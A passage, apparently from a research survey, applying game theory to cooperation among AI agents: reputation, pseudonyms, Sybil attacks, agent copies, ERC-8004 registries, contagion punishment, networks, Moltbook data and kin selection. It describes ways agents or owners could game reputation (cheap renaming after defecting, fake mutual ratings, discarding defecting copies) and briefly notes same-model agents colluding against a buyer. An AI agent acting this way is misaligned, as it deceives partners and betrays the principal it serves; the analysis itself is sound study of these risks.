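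Each score is a distance from the centre of the ordinary population, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's most extreme score is 1. Ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent 0.90. Ordinary agents given the authoritarian agent's memory averaged 0.60, nearly 60% of the way from the ordinary average to the authoritarian one. The authoritarian persona with ordinary agents' memories scored 0.57. An agent's memory therefore affected its test results about as much as the persona its designers had written.

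All twenty recipients shared one donor with an extreme personality, so a more typical donor might have less effect. The tests also didn't measure cooperation in a social dilemma.

The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, during the simulation and let it continue for a day. In a comparison run without the swap, an agent called Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages. After the swap, Mary sent that account none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn's account, which now held Leonard's memory and was writing to Leonard's old contacts. This was a single swap, and 30 messages are far fewer than 574, but what remained of the relationship followed the memory rather than the account name.

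Someone who buys an account with an excellent record and deletes its memory may get the good reputation without much of the behaviour that earned it.

### When a new name is cheap

Accounts and principals can be held responsible only if they can't easily change their names. Friedman and Resnick analyse this with a game that has the same payoffs as the running example. Players meet at random, and everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round newcomers replace some of the players, so each player plays again with probability w. If names are permanent, a simple rule supports almost complete cooperation: refuse to help anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and help everyone else, including newcomers.

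The rule fails if new names are free. A player who cooperates under one name gets b − c = 1 per round. A player who defects, takes a new name and defects again gets b = 2 per round, because each partner sees a harmless newcomer. If a name costs f, this player gets 2 − f, so renaming pays unless f is greater than c, the 1 that a defector saves. Since a defector needs the new name only if it plays again, the exact condition for deterring it is

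wf > c.

With w = 0.8, a name must cost more than 1.25.

This calculation assumes one partner per round, but an AI account can deal with many partners at once. An account with 1,000 instances could defect on 1,000 partners before the first complaint reaches the registry. Defecting would save it 1,000, so a name would have to cost more than that to deter this, and few small, honest users could afford one. A registry could instead limit how many deals a new account may have open, which would slow honest newcomers but not shut them out.

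Even a moderate fee affects people unequally. Friedman and Resnick consider players who stay for ten rounds on average, some so wealthy that money matters to them only a hundredth as much as to the others. The fee must be over 100 to outweigh the 1 that a wealthy player gains by defecting. A poor player can expect to earn at most about 10 from the whole game, so they would never join.

The alternative to a fee is to distrust newcomers. Established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to help anyway. Each time, the newcomer misses out on help worth b = 2. If players stay for a long time and newcomers are rare, defecting in half of these meetings is enough, because the newcomer's expected loss of 1 cancels what a player saves by defecting and returning under a new name. Online traders of cards for the game Magic had a similar custom, in which the trader without a reputation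 sent a card first and hoped the other would reciprocate.

Honest newcomers are penalized too, because other players cannot tell them from renamed defectors. Each newcomer loses 1 on average at the start and recovers about half of this later, when it is established and defects against newcomers itself. The other half is never recovered, because an established player who defects saves only 1 while the newcomer loses 2. Averaged over everyone, the payoff per round is 1 − (1 − w)/(1 + w), compared with 1 under full cooperation. That is 0.995 if names last 100 rounds on average, but only 0.89 if they last five. If every agent took a new name for each task, none would become established or have a reputation to protect.

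Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes happen and the population is large, no arrangement does substantially better than distrusting every newcomer at first. It would be kinder to distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody misbehaved, but if 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, somebody will misbehave in practically every round, so newcomers would still be distrusted almost all the time.

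### One party posing as many

An agent can escape a bad record by changing its name, and a party that holds many names at once can manufacture a good record by having its accounts praise one another. Anything one account gives another stays with the owner. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which showed that such attacks are always possible without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

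Without an authority, two strangers can prove they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard computing puzzle at the same moment. But a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 100 puzzles at once and pose as 100 parties. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak computer can pass them one after another under any number of names. Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, a party that controls five accepted names can admit as many more as it likes.

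Puzzles look especially unpromising for AI agents, because a puzzle easy enough for an agent on someone's phone to solve would hardly slow down a data centre.

*AgentValve* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage from false names without detecting them. Honest agents cap how much trust they extend to each agent they know, and trust reaches strangers only through these links. An attacker can create a million accounts behind one link, but together they can't draw more trust than honest agents have extended to that part of the network. The drawback is again distrust of newcomers, because an honest agent that nobody knows gets no trust either.

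### When one agent becomes two

Unlike a renamed agent, a copy has a real claim to the original's history. Suppose an agent with a good record makes nine copies. If each copy inherits that record as its own, the owner can let all nine defect once, keep the gains, and discard them without damaging the original's record. Distrusting newcomers wouldn't help, because the copies don't look like newcomers. If the copies inherit nothing, an honest company that expands from one agent to ten has to build nine reputations from scratch. An owner could also move the original's money to a copy and let the original default on its debts.

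Chan and colleagues offer tentative rules for identifiers. A saved session keeps its identifier when a user reloads it. When a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to their common ancestor. A system that combines several instances also gets a new identifier, linked to those of its parts. The links let partners look up an agent's history, but the rules don't specify how much of the ancestor's reputation a branch should inherit, or who is responsible for the ancestor's obligations. A user can also continue an old conversation without a link to it by pasting it into a new session.

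Arbel and colleagues address the debts by proposing the A-corp, a type of company that people own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would count an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The agents could copy themselves, merge or disappear without changing who owed what, just as an ordinary company keeps its debts when its staff change. The owners would have to be publicly identified, so they could not get a clean start by setting up a second A-corp.

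Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to become coherent agents over time. Agents need money and computing power to do anything, so those in charge of an A-corp would give access only to others that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and die out. This selection argument depends on agents responding to incentives as the theory assumes. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, think the law needs only to divide rights and duties among humans. Arbel and colleagues answer that owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. Similarly, Wal-Mart can't prevent every crime by an employee, and the law punishes the employee as well as the company. The comparison is weaker where an owner can easily replace an agent that causes losses, as is usual in the donation game.

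Much of the difficulty goes away if an agent's record of behavior is kept separate from its record of debts and good standing. Evidence about how an agent behaves is relevant to every copy with the same weights, instructions and memory, so partners of all the copies should see it. Debts and good standing should stay with the owner, and a defection by one copy should count against all of that owner's copies. If the owner sells a copy, the buyer should get the record of its behavior but not the seller's debts or good standing.

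### What current identity schemes bind

Researchers have been proposing identifiers for agents since at least *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which suggested using them to link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an identity should bind together an operator, the address where the agent can be reached, the model or software version, the authority to spend from a wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

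Each existing scheme covers part of this. The most closely studied is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several older tools.

| Scheme | What it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs, as Chan and colleagues propose | A session to its system's documentation, past incidents and related instances | Agents that users run themselves, and whether the issuer is honest |
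| Decentralized Identifiers, from the web standards body W3C | A name to whoever controls it | How the holder behaves |
| Website certificates | A web domain to the key its operator uses | How the operator behaves |
| Agent cards in Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol | An agent to a description of what it offers | Whether to trust it |
| ERC-8004 | A token to an owner's wallet and a file describing the agent | Who controls the wallet, and whether reviewers are separate people |

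Instance IDs have to withstand attackers who might alter an ID on its way to a partner, issue a false one in somebody else's name, or attach a real one to a different instance. Chan and colleagues think existing cryptography can handle all three attacks, but it can't make an ID's contents accurate. They point out that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's risks. An owner could also lend an ID to someone else, although the borrower might ruin its record.

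Under ERC-8004, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. The token points to a file that can be changed at any time, so the same name can pass to a new owner or a different agent. Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains by May 13. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

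The registry's ratings had all the weaknesses that the theory predicts. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. Posting a rating typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. More than 98% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparently coordinated false identities. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings left.

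Scores also have no practical upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

The standard's designers didn't intend partners to rely on a raw average of ratings. They warn in the specification that false identities can distort it, and they leave others to build systems for judging reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such system existed yet, so in May agents had little reason to believe the ratings the registry recorded.

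### Privacy and permanent names

Tying every agent to a verified person or company would make both renaming and Sybil attacks much harder, but it would also expose people. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could follow an agent's ID from one service to another, as they follow web users with cookies, and learn a lot about its user. Governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

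Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, reply that accountability suffers because people can discard their names, not because they are anonymous. They propose pseudonyms that hide people's identities but are limited to one per person, which people would get at in-person gatherings.

Friedman and Resnick reach a similar answer with cryptography. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one permanent pseudonym for a setting, such as an auction site. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so even the intermediary can't link the name to the person. Partners can then trust newcomers who use such a name, because a defector can't get a second one there.

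For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to people or companies, since anyone can start another agent. The scheme also requires deciding how widely one name applies. If a person uses one pseudonym for all online trade, every marketplace can see their bad record, but also everything they bought. Using a separate name for each marketplace gives them more privacy, but a bad record in one doesn't carry over to the others.

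Chan and colleagues propose limiting the exposure by showing each party only the details it needs and by asking for IDs mainly where agents can do serious damage, such as large financial transactions. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with tighter limits.

These replies work better for accountability than for prediction. A permanent pseudonym is enough to make a defector bear the consequences, even if nobody learns who it is. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing details of its model, instructions and memory, which its principal may have good reason to keep private. A supplier's agent could predict a buyer's agent very well by reading its instructions, but it might also find in them the highest price the buyer will pay.

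## Large populations, random partners and networks

Agents that share no public record can still reciprocate if they recognise each other and keep meeting, but in a large population they rarely meet twice. If a marketplace pairs 1,000 agents at random in every round, the probability that an agent meets its current partner again in the next round is 1/999, or about 0.001. Direct reciprocity in the running example needs that probability to be above 1/2.

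The next round isn't their only chance, though. If the market continues for another round with probability w, and two particular agents meet in any given round with probability p, they will meet again before the market ends with probability

wp/(1 − w(1 − p)).

With 1,000 agents, this exceeds 1/2 only when w is above 0.999, or more than 1,000 rounds on average. In the running example, the average number of rounds always has to exceed the number of agents. People seldom trade with strangers that often, but software might complete 1,000 rounds in an afternoon. Each agent would also have to keep a separate record for each of its 999 partners for as long as the market lasts.

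### Number, anonymity and simultaneous play

A large market differs from a repeated two-player game in several ways, some more harmful to cooperation than others. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that having more players is not in itself an obstacle. If everyone sees every move and stops cooperating for good after any defection, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. A defector therefore loses overall if w is above 1/2, whether there are ten agents or 10,000.

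Population size matters because adding players usually leaves less information about each one. Suppose a platform publishes only the total number of defections in each round. If 1,000 agents each defect by accident 5% of the time, the total typically varies by about seven from one round to the next, so nobody would notice one deliberate defection. Wolitzky shows that as the number of players grows and the amount of public information stays fixed, players end up acting almost as if there were no future rounds.

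Anonymity is a separate problem, because an agent that can't recognise its partners can't retaliate against one that cheated it, even if they meet again the next day.

Playing many games at once does not necessarily make cooperation harder to sustain. Wolitzky describes a result by Bernheim and Whinston about companies that compete in several markets. An account that plays 100 identical games at once can gain 100 times as much by defecting in all of them, but its partners can also punish it in all 100. The condition on w stays the same, provided that everyone observes all the games.

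Parallel play can even help direct reciprocity. If every account in a market of 1,000 makes 100 deals per round, each with a different partner, two particular accounts meet with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. The average number of rounds needed for reciprocity falls from 1,000 to about 11. But each account's instances have to share what they learn, so that if a partner cheats one instance, the record reaches whichever instance meets that partner next.

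### Punishment that spreads through the population

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. Under Kandori's contagion strategy, everyone starts by cooperating, but an agent that meets a defector, or defects itself, then defects against every later partner.

Suppose agent A defects against agent B in the first round. In the second round A and B both defect, probably against two agents that have not yet seen a defection. Those two then start defecting too, which makes four defectors in the third round and up to eight in the fourth. In a population of 1,000, about 640 agents are defecting after ten rounds and nearly all after 13. Agent A gets 2 instead of 1 from each cooperator it meets early, but later it meets only defectors and gets nothing.

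Whether A comes out ahead depends on how many cooperators it can expect to meet before the punishment catches up with it. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, derive a formula for this. In the running example, defecting doesn't pay if A can expect fewer than half of its partners to be cooperators. With 1,000 agents, this requires w to be above about 0.93, or 14 rounds on average. The table compares the average number of rounds that the running example needs under different conditions:

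| Agents | Everyone sees every move | Each victim retaliates separately | Punishment spreads by contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 29 |

Contagion takes so few rounds because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. Ten doublings produce about 1,000 defectors, and 20 produce about a million.

The threat works only if agents will carry it out, and Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains why they may not want to. After A cheats B, B knows that only a few agents have turned to defection. If B keeps cooperating, it slows the contagion and keeps more partners cooperative for later. The longer B expects to play, the more attractive this becomes. Kandori's answer works only if the loss from cooperating with a defector outweighs this benefit. Camera and Gioffré calculate a loss that is large enough whatever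 agents believe about how far the contagion has spread. For 1,000 agents with the payoffs of the running example, it would be 998, whereas the actual loss is 1.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all agents return to cooperation. The chance of this amnesty is set so that an agent that has seen no defections is indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion. Once others are defecting, one more defection does less damage, because many of the agents it would affect would soon have defected anyway. An agent that has seen a defection therefore prefers to punish. In a market of 1,000 agents with w = 0.99, an amnesty after about 6% of rounds would achieve this.

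A platform could easily publish a random number for all its agents. Ellison found a way to do without one by treating the rounds as several separate games. If rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on make up one game, a defection in round 1 leads to punishment only in every tenth round.

Contagion is harder to use between buyers and sellers. A buyer who receives one bad product has little reason to stop buying, since other sellers are probably still honest. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) solves this problem with a long opening phase in which buyers note any cheating but don't yet react. When the phase ends, a buyer who was cheated can assume that the cheating started long ago and has spread, so refusing to buy makes sense.

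### What each agent has to remember

In Kandori's version, each agent has to remember only whether it has ever taken part in a round with a defection. With Ellison's amnesties, agents need only the outcome of the last round and the latest random number. Memory therefore helps in contagion even when agents don't know who their partners were. The opening phase for buyers and sellers requires more memory, because a buyer may have to remember one bad deal for a long time before acting on it.

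Wholly stateless agents can't respond to past defections, because the instance that meets the next partner doesn't know that an earlier instance met a defector. If every agent is stateless, a defection has no later consequences, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A single line in each account's memory file would be enough to change that, if all the account's instances read it before they act.

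Cooperation can survive some stateless agents in the population. Suppose they always cooperate, while all the others follow the contagion strategy. The stateless agents never punish, so a defector keeps getting 2 from each one it meets. If they make up half the population, the defector still averages 1 per round, as much as a cooperator earns, even after all the agents with memory have started defecting. More than half of the agents must therefore have memory, however long the market lasts. In general, the share with memory must exceed c/b.

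### Mistakes and constant defectors

Agents using the contagion strategy react to accidental defections as they do to cheating. If each of 1,000 agents defects by mistake once in 1,000 rounds, there is about one mistake per round, so a new contagion would start soon after every amnesty. Ellison proved that his version can tolerate sufficiently rare mistakes in a population of a given size. Wolitzky notes that this guarantee doesn't hold if the population grows while the error rate stays the same.

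Agents that always defect do more damage than occasional mistakes. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya about anonymous populations in which each player has a small, independent chance of being one that always defects. If the population is large enough, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to those of universal defection, no matter how patient the players are.

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of being a constant defector, there will usually be between seven and 13 of them. If a normal agent also defects all the time, the others see what they would have seen with one more constant defector, so they behave almost exactly as before. The agent saves 1 whenever it would have cooperated and loses almost nothing, and the same is true for every other normal agent.

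This is a serious problem for open markets of AI agents, because somebody will probably deploy an agent that takes whatever it can get. Recognising partners doesn't solve it if the same two rarely meet. An agent learns about only one of its 999 potential partners each round, so by the time it has learned about most of them, punishment comes too late to deter anyone. Wolitzky's remedy is gossip, which lets an agent learn about many others at once, as a public record does.

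### Networks on which strategies spread locally

Network reciprocity works even for agents without memory, because it depends on who interacts with whom and who copies whom. The simplest example is a ring in which each agent plays the donation game with its two neighbours. Some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. Now and then, a copy of one of its neighbours replaces a randomly chosen agent, and the neighbour that earned more is more likely to be copied.

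Suppose the cooperators occupy one stretch of the ring. The population can then change only where cooperators and defectors meet:

| Who drops out | Earnings of the neighbouring cooperator | Earnings of the neighbouring defector |
|---|---|---|
| The last defector before the border | b − 2c | 0 |
| The last cooperator before the border | 2b − 2c | b |

In both rows the cooperator has earned more if b is greater than 2c. The stretch of cooperators therefore tends to grow when b/c exceeds 2, which is the number of neighbours. For networks in which everyone has k neighbours, the condition is

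b/c > k.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, prove a more general version that applies when payoffs have only a small effect on who gets copied and the population is much larger than k. Under this condition, a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. If each agent's neighbours make up roughly half the population or more, selection never favours cooperation.

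The running example narrowly fails on the ring because b/c is exactly 2. It can pass if agents deal more with one neighbour than the other. Allen and colleagues replace k with an effective number of neighbours, which is lower when dealings are uneven. If each agent on the ring has 90% of its dealings with one neighbour and 10% with the other, the effective number is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.22, which b/c easily exceeds.

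The result also depends on how agents replace one another. Suppose that agents are picked from the whole ring according to their earnings, and each one picked replaces a neighbour with a copy of itself. At the border, the defector earns b and the cooperator only b − 2c, so the defector is more likely to expand, however large b is. Allen and colleagues prove that selection never favours cooperation under this rule. For selection to favour cooperation on the ring, agents must compete locally for the chance to be copied, as well as interact with their neighbours.

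### Whether AI strategies spread this way

Model weights usually don't spread by local copying. When a developer replaces a model, all its customers get the new version, wherever they are in a trading network, so a cluster of cooperative agents can't keep its own weights and gradually expand. Customers who switch developers create some competition, but they probably look at prices, reviews and public rankings more than at how well their trading partners' agents are doing. Their choices resemble selection across the whole ring more than local copying.

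Prompts and agent software are better candidates. A business might ask a successful trading partner for its agent's instructions, and firms in one industry could share templates. But businesses often copy competitors they never trade with, so the network in which they copy each other differs from the one in which their agents exchange benefits. Cooperation would also require b/c above 200 for an agent that deals equally with 200 partners.

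*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a study for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations on several types of network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which spread by replication and changed by mutation. Cooperation survived in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, where most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. It swung between extremes when every agent was linked to every other, or when all the links ran through one central agent. Cooperation was associated with higher fitness on most of the other networks, but not on these two.

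The better results on sparse networks fit the theory, but b/c > k doesn't explain why cooperation also survived when everyone was linked to everyone else. The games were repeated, so direct reciprocity may have helped, and GPT-4o cooperated readily in other experiments. Prompts in Hindi drifted towards defection and those in French were the most volatile, although the payoffs didn't depend on language. Because the model's weights stayed the same throughout, the study is evidence about how prompts evolve rather than how models do.

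Other experiments placed agents on networks without letting the successful ones multiply. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) describes ring experiments with two, four or six neighbours, in which people sustained cooperation whenever b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. Language models instead cooperated more in well-mixed groups than on networks. The theory of network reciprocity gives an individual agent no reason to cooperate just because it has few neighbours, so this result isn't evidence against it.

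The evidence from people is also mixed. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which human cooperation settled at similar levels on different types of network, although theorists had expected networks with hubs to do better. With language models, the hubs' personalities may matter more. In *NetworkGames* (2025), which gave agents different personalities, sociable and helpful hubs quickly raised mutual cooperation to about 70%, while hubs with a "rational" personality failed to sustain it. However, a designer chose those hubs rather than letting them emerge through selection.

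### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People can't post on it directly, but they can give an agent access and tell it what to do. The site let researchers observe a very large number of agents that mostly had no history with one another.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Both agents had replied in only 4.1% of the 148,273 pairs in which at least one had replied to the other. Almost 89% of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went deeper than four levels. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed about 148,000 agents for a month and found an even lower rate of mutual commenting, 2.9%.

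These rates are low, but higher than chance alone would produce. If the agents in the nine-day study had chosen whom to answer at random, far fewer than 1% of pairs would have been mutual. Some of the difference probably comes from a small core of very active agents that often encountered each other, since at least half of the agents never replied to anyone.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that Moltbook's agents influenced one another. What an agent wrote hardly changed in response to votes or to the agents it dealt with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the community never agreed on its leading members. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. They say the agents have individual memory, so if they are right, private records weren't enough. This would fit the theory of large populations,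 in which what one agent learns has to reach others before it can affect a stranger's behaviour. But they had no comparable site with a shared memory. They also suggest that an agent's posts may simply reflect its underlying model and initial instructions, which would limit what a shared memory could change.

Feng and colleagues found more of a reaction, with agents tending to post more after one of their posts had received many upvotes. Agents also objected when automated posts creating a digital token flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on February 9. Feng and colleagues collected 886 posts about the flood from communities unrelated to such tokens, and 305 were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities the flood had never reached. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because agents can post more often without changing what they write about, and complaining about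 spam on the current page doesn't require remembering who posted it.

None of this directly measures cooperation. An agent gives up almost nothing by replying, and the reply may not benefit the recipient, so replies between two agents are weak evidence that they would return a favour when doing so required a sacrifice. An exchange of insults also counts as reciprocal.

It's also unclear how many of the agents acted on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were steering many of them. Another 3,734 accounts, or 13.7%, showed signs of coordination, such as similar names, matching activity or identical posts. One operation posted the same instruction to create digital tokens 2,411 times under 136 names. Replies between accounts with the same owner raise the rate of reciprocity, while spam accounts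 that comment everywhere and get no answer lower it. The 4.1% figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often independent agents reply to each other.

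## Copies of one model as kin

Two agents that meet as strangers may run on the same weights, which makes them more alike than identical twins. Animals often help close relatives even when they get nothing back, and this requires no memory of past favours. If copies of a model count as relatives, kin selection might make them cooperate too.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a simple condition for kin selection in 1964. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that natural selection favours a cooperative behaviour if

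rb > c,

where b and c are the benefit and cost of helping, as in the donation game, and r is how closely the recipient is related to the actor.

People often think of r as the share of genes that two relatives have in common. For the rule to work, though, r has to measure how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the actor's trait. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a formula for this, which in slightly different notation is

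r = (Q − A)/(1 − A).

Q is the probability that the actor and the recipient carry the same version of the gene for the behaviour, and A is the corresponding probability for two random members of the population.

If 90% of the agents in a market are givers, 10% are takers, and they meet at random, two partners are the same type 82% of the time. So are any two agents picked at random, so Q equals A and r is zero. Givers resemble most of their partners, but this gives them no advantage because takers meet givers just as often.

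Givers gain an advantage only if they meet one another more often than chance would produce. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and a random agent otherwise. A giver then receives help more often than a taker does, which is worth rb on average, and it pays c. If x is the share of givers, replicator dynamics gives

dx/dt = (rb − c)x(1 − x).

When r = 0, this is the same equation as at the start, where cooperation died out. In the running example, r must exceed 1/2 for cooperation to spread, so helping a full sibling (r = 1/2) would only break even.

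### Why identical copies need not cooperate

In some cases, but not all, copies of a model have r = 1, so they should help each other whenever b is greater than c. For example, suppose a giving model and a taking model each deal only with their own copies. The giver's users earn 1 and the taker's users earn 0, so businesses that copy whoever earns more will switch to the giver.

But the argument only works if both models are present. The factor x(1 − x) in the equation measures how much the population varies, and it is zero when all agents are the same. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* derives a more general version of the rule in which change is also proportional to this variation. If every agent is an identical taker, selection can't change the population, and the agents go on earning 0 even though each one always meets a perfect copy of itself. r is also undefined, because its formula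 becomes zero divided by zero. Whether the copies cooperate then depends on how their developer trained them.

Prompts can reintroduce variation. Suppose every business in a market uses the same giving model, and half of them add an instruction to take whatever the other side offers and give nothing. The businesses now differ only in that instruction, so it is the trait that can spread. If they meet at random, r in Hamilton's rule is zero for the instruction, even though the agents share every weight, and the takers multiply just as they would in a population of unrelated models.

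Copies may also compete with one another. Levin and West (2017), in *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, examine this problem for the self-copying molecules with which life probably began. A molecule that drifts only a short distance stays close to its own copies, so r is high, but those copies need the same raw materials. Levin and West write a for the share of competition that takes place within the local group. Selection then favours cooperation if

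rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0.

The last term appears because helping adds b − c to the group's success, and some of that gain is taken from neighbours that also carry the trait. For perfect copies the condition simplifies to (1 − a)(b − c) > 0. Any help with b > c can therefore spread when the copies compete only with outsiders (a = 0), but helping gains nothing when they compete only with each other (a = 1). The limit on a is lower for imperfect relatives, and with r = 0.8 in the running example, cooperation needs a to be below 0.75.

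A company could create this kind of local competition by accident. If it has a fixed budget for 100 instances and gives more computing power to those with the best results, whatever one copy gains through another's help comes out of the budget for the rest. Training that scores a model's samples only against one another, as in the earlier example, creates the same competition. If the budget instead grows with the group's total output, some of the gain comes from outside the group and a falls below 1.

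*Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* describes an extreme example of competition between relatives in nature. In many species of fig wasp, the males never leave the fig in which they hatched, and compete there for the females. Males of some species have jaws that can cut off a rival's head. Across species, injuries showed no significant relationship with how closely the rivals were related, although one might expect less violence where rivals are usually brothers. A male that spares his brother helps one relative at the expense of others who are just as closely related.

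Finally, copies often work for principals with opposed interests, such as a buyer and a seller whose agents run the same model. If the buyer's agent gives up 1 so that the seller's agent gains 2, the two agents together are better off, but the buyer has lost money. The buyer would probably call this collusion and has a reason to change the prompt or find another agent.

### Clonal animals

Some animals also reproduce by making near-perfect copies of themselves, and they cooperate to very different degrees. Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013), in *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, studied an ant on Okinawa. Each colony contained only one clonal line, and average relatedness within colonies was 0.99. The ants discriminated against workers from other colonies, especially those from unrelated lines, which helps explain why relatedness stayed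 so high.

*Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* reports that different aphid clones often live together on one plant and compete for food and space, and that this mixing can hinder the evolution of soldiers that defend the colony. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* reports very little evidence that aphids can tell members of their own clone from others. In a mixed colony, an aphid that can't tell them apart will give some of its help to members of other clones, however closely related it is to its own.

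Cheats can also be clones, because cloning preserves a tendency to cheat as faithfully as a tendency to help. *Cancer*, an ecological account of tumours, describes a single clone of Cape honeybee workers that has been invading the colonies of another African honeybee since 1990. The invaders lay eggs in the colony, and their hosts raise the eggs into more egg-laying workers, which can kill the colony. In a Japanese ant species whose females normally all share the work, one line lays more eggs and does little else.

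A company that admits only its own unmodified agents to a shared task is in a similar position to the Okinawan ants. An open marketplace is more like the aphids' plant, because copies of many models mix there. If someone modifies a cooperative agent to take more than it gives, and others copy the modified version, the result resembles the cheating line of ants.

### Recognising helpers by a tag

When different types mix, helpers can raise r by choosing whom to help. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated agents that choose by tag, a visible characteristic with no meaning of its own. Each of 100 agents had a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. In each generation an agent had three chances to help a randomly chosen agent, and did so if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Agents that earned more left more offspring, which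 inherited their tag and tolerance with occasional mutations.

The agents had no memory and knew nothing about one another's past, but they still helped in 73.6% of encounters over 30,000 generations when b was ten times c. When b was twice c, as in the running example, the rate was 24.7%. Agents also had to meet often enough, since the rate was below 5% when they had only one or two chances to help per generation.

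Cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. Agents with similar tags helped each other, prospered and soon made up over three quarters of the population. Then a mutant would appear with a similar tag but a lower tolerance. It received help from most of the others but gave little, so its offspring multiplied and the rate of helping fell. But these offspring had inherited the same tag, so they helped one another, and cooperation recovered as they took over.

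A tag works when it predicts behaviour, even if its carriers have no recent common ancestor. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of Hamilton's rule covers such cases. Biologists use the name "green beard" for a gene that causes both the tag and the helping, after an imaginary gene that makes its carriers grow green beards and help others who have them.

An impostor has the beard but doesn't help. In Riolo and colleagues' model, tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents with identical tags had to help each other. This ruled out the most damaging kind of impostor. When the biologists Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse to help partners with identical tags, the rate of helping fell to about 1.5%. In a later version, some agents displayed a tag but had permanently lost the ability to help. They usually took over within 20 generations, and all helping stopped.

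Helpers may escape by changing their tag. In a model by Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, defectors eventually copy any tag that cooperators use and destroy cooperation based on it. Cooperators with a new tag can then spread until defectors copy that one too. If there are K possible tags, and mutations between all combinations of tag and behaviour are equally likely, cooperators are more common than defectors over the long run when

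b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The running example requires at least four tags. The condition is much harder to meet if the tag and the behaviour usually mutate separately, because a helper's defecting offspring then tend to keep its tag. Why agents would favour similar partners in the first place also needs explaining. In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) report that tags alone may not be enough to sustain widespread cooperation unless a bias towards similar partners has already evolved.

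A model's name is a poor tag for deciding which agents to cooperate with, because any agent can claim to be Claude or GPT, and even a genuine copy may have an owner who has told it not to help others. A certificate covering the model's weights could prevent false claims, but it would also have to cover the prompt to rule out copies with such instructions.

### How language models respond to labels

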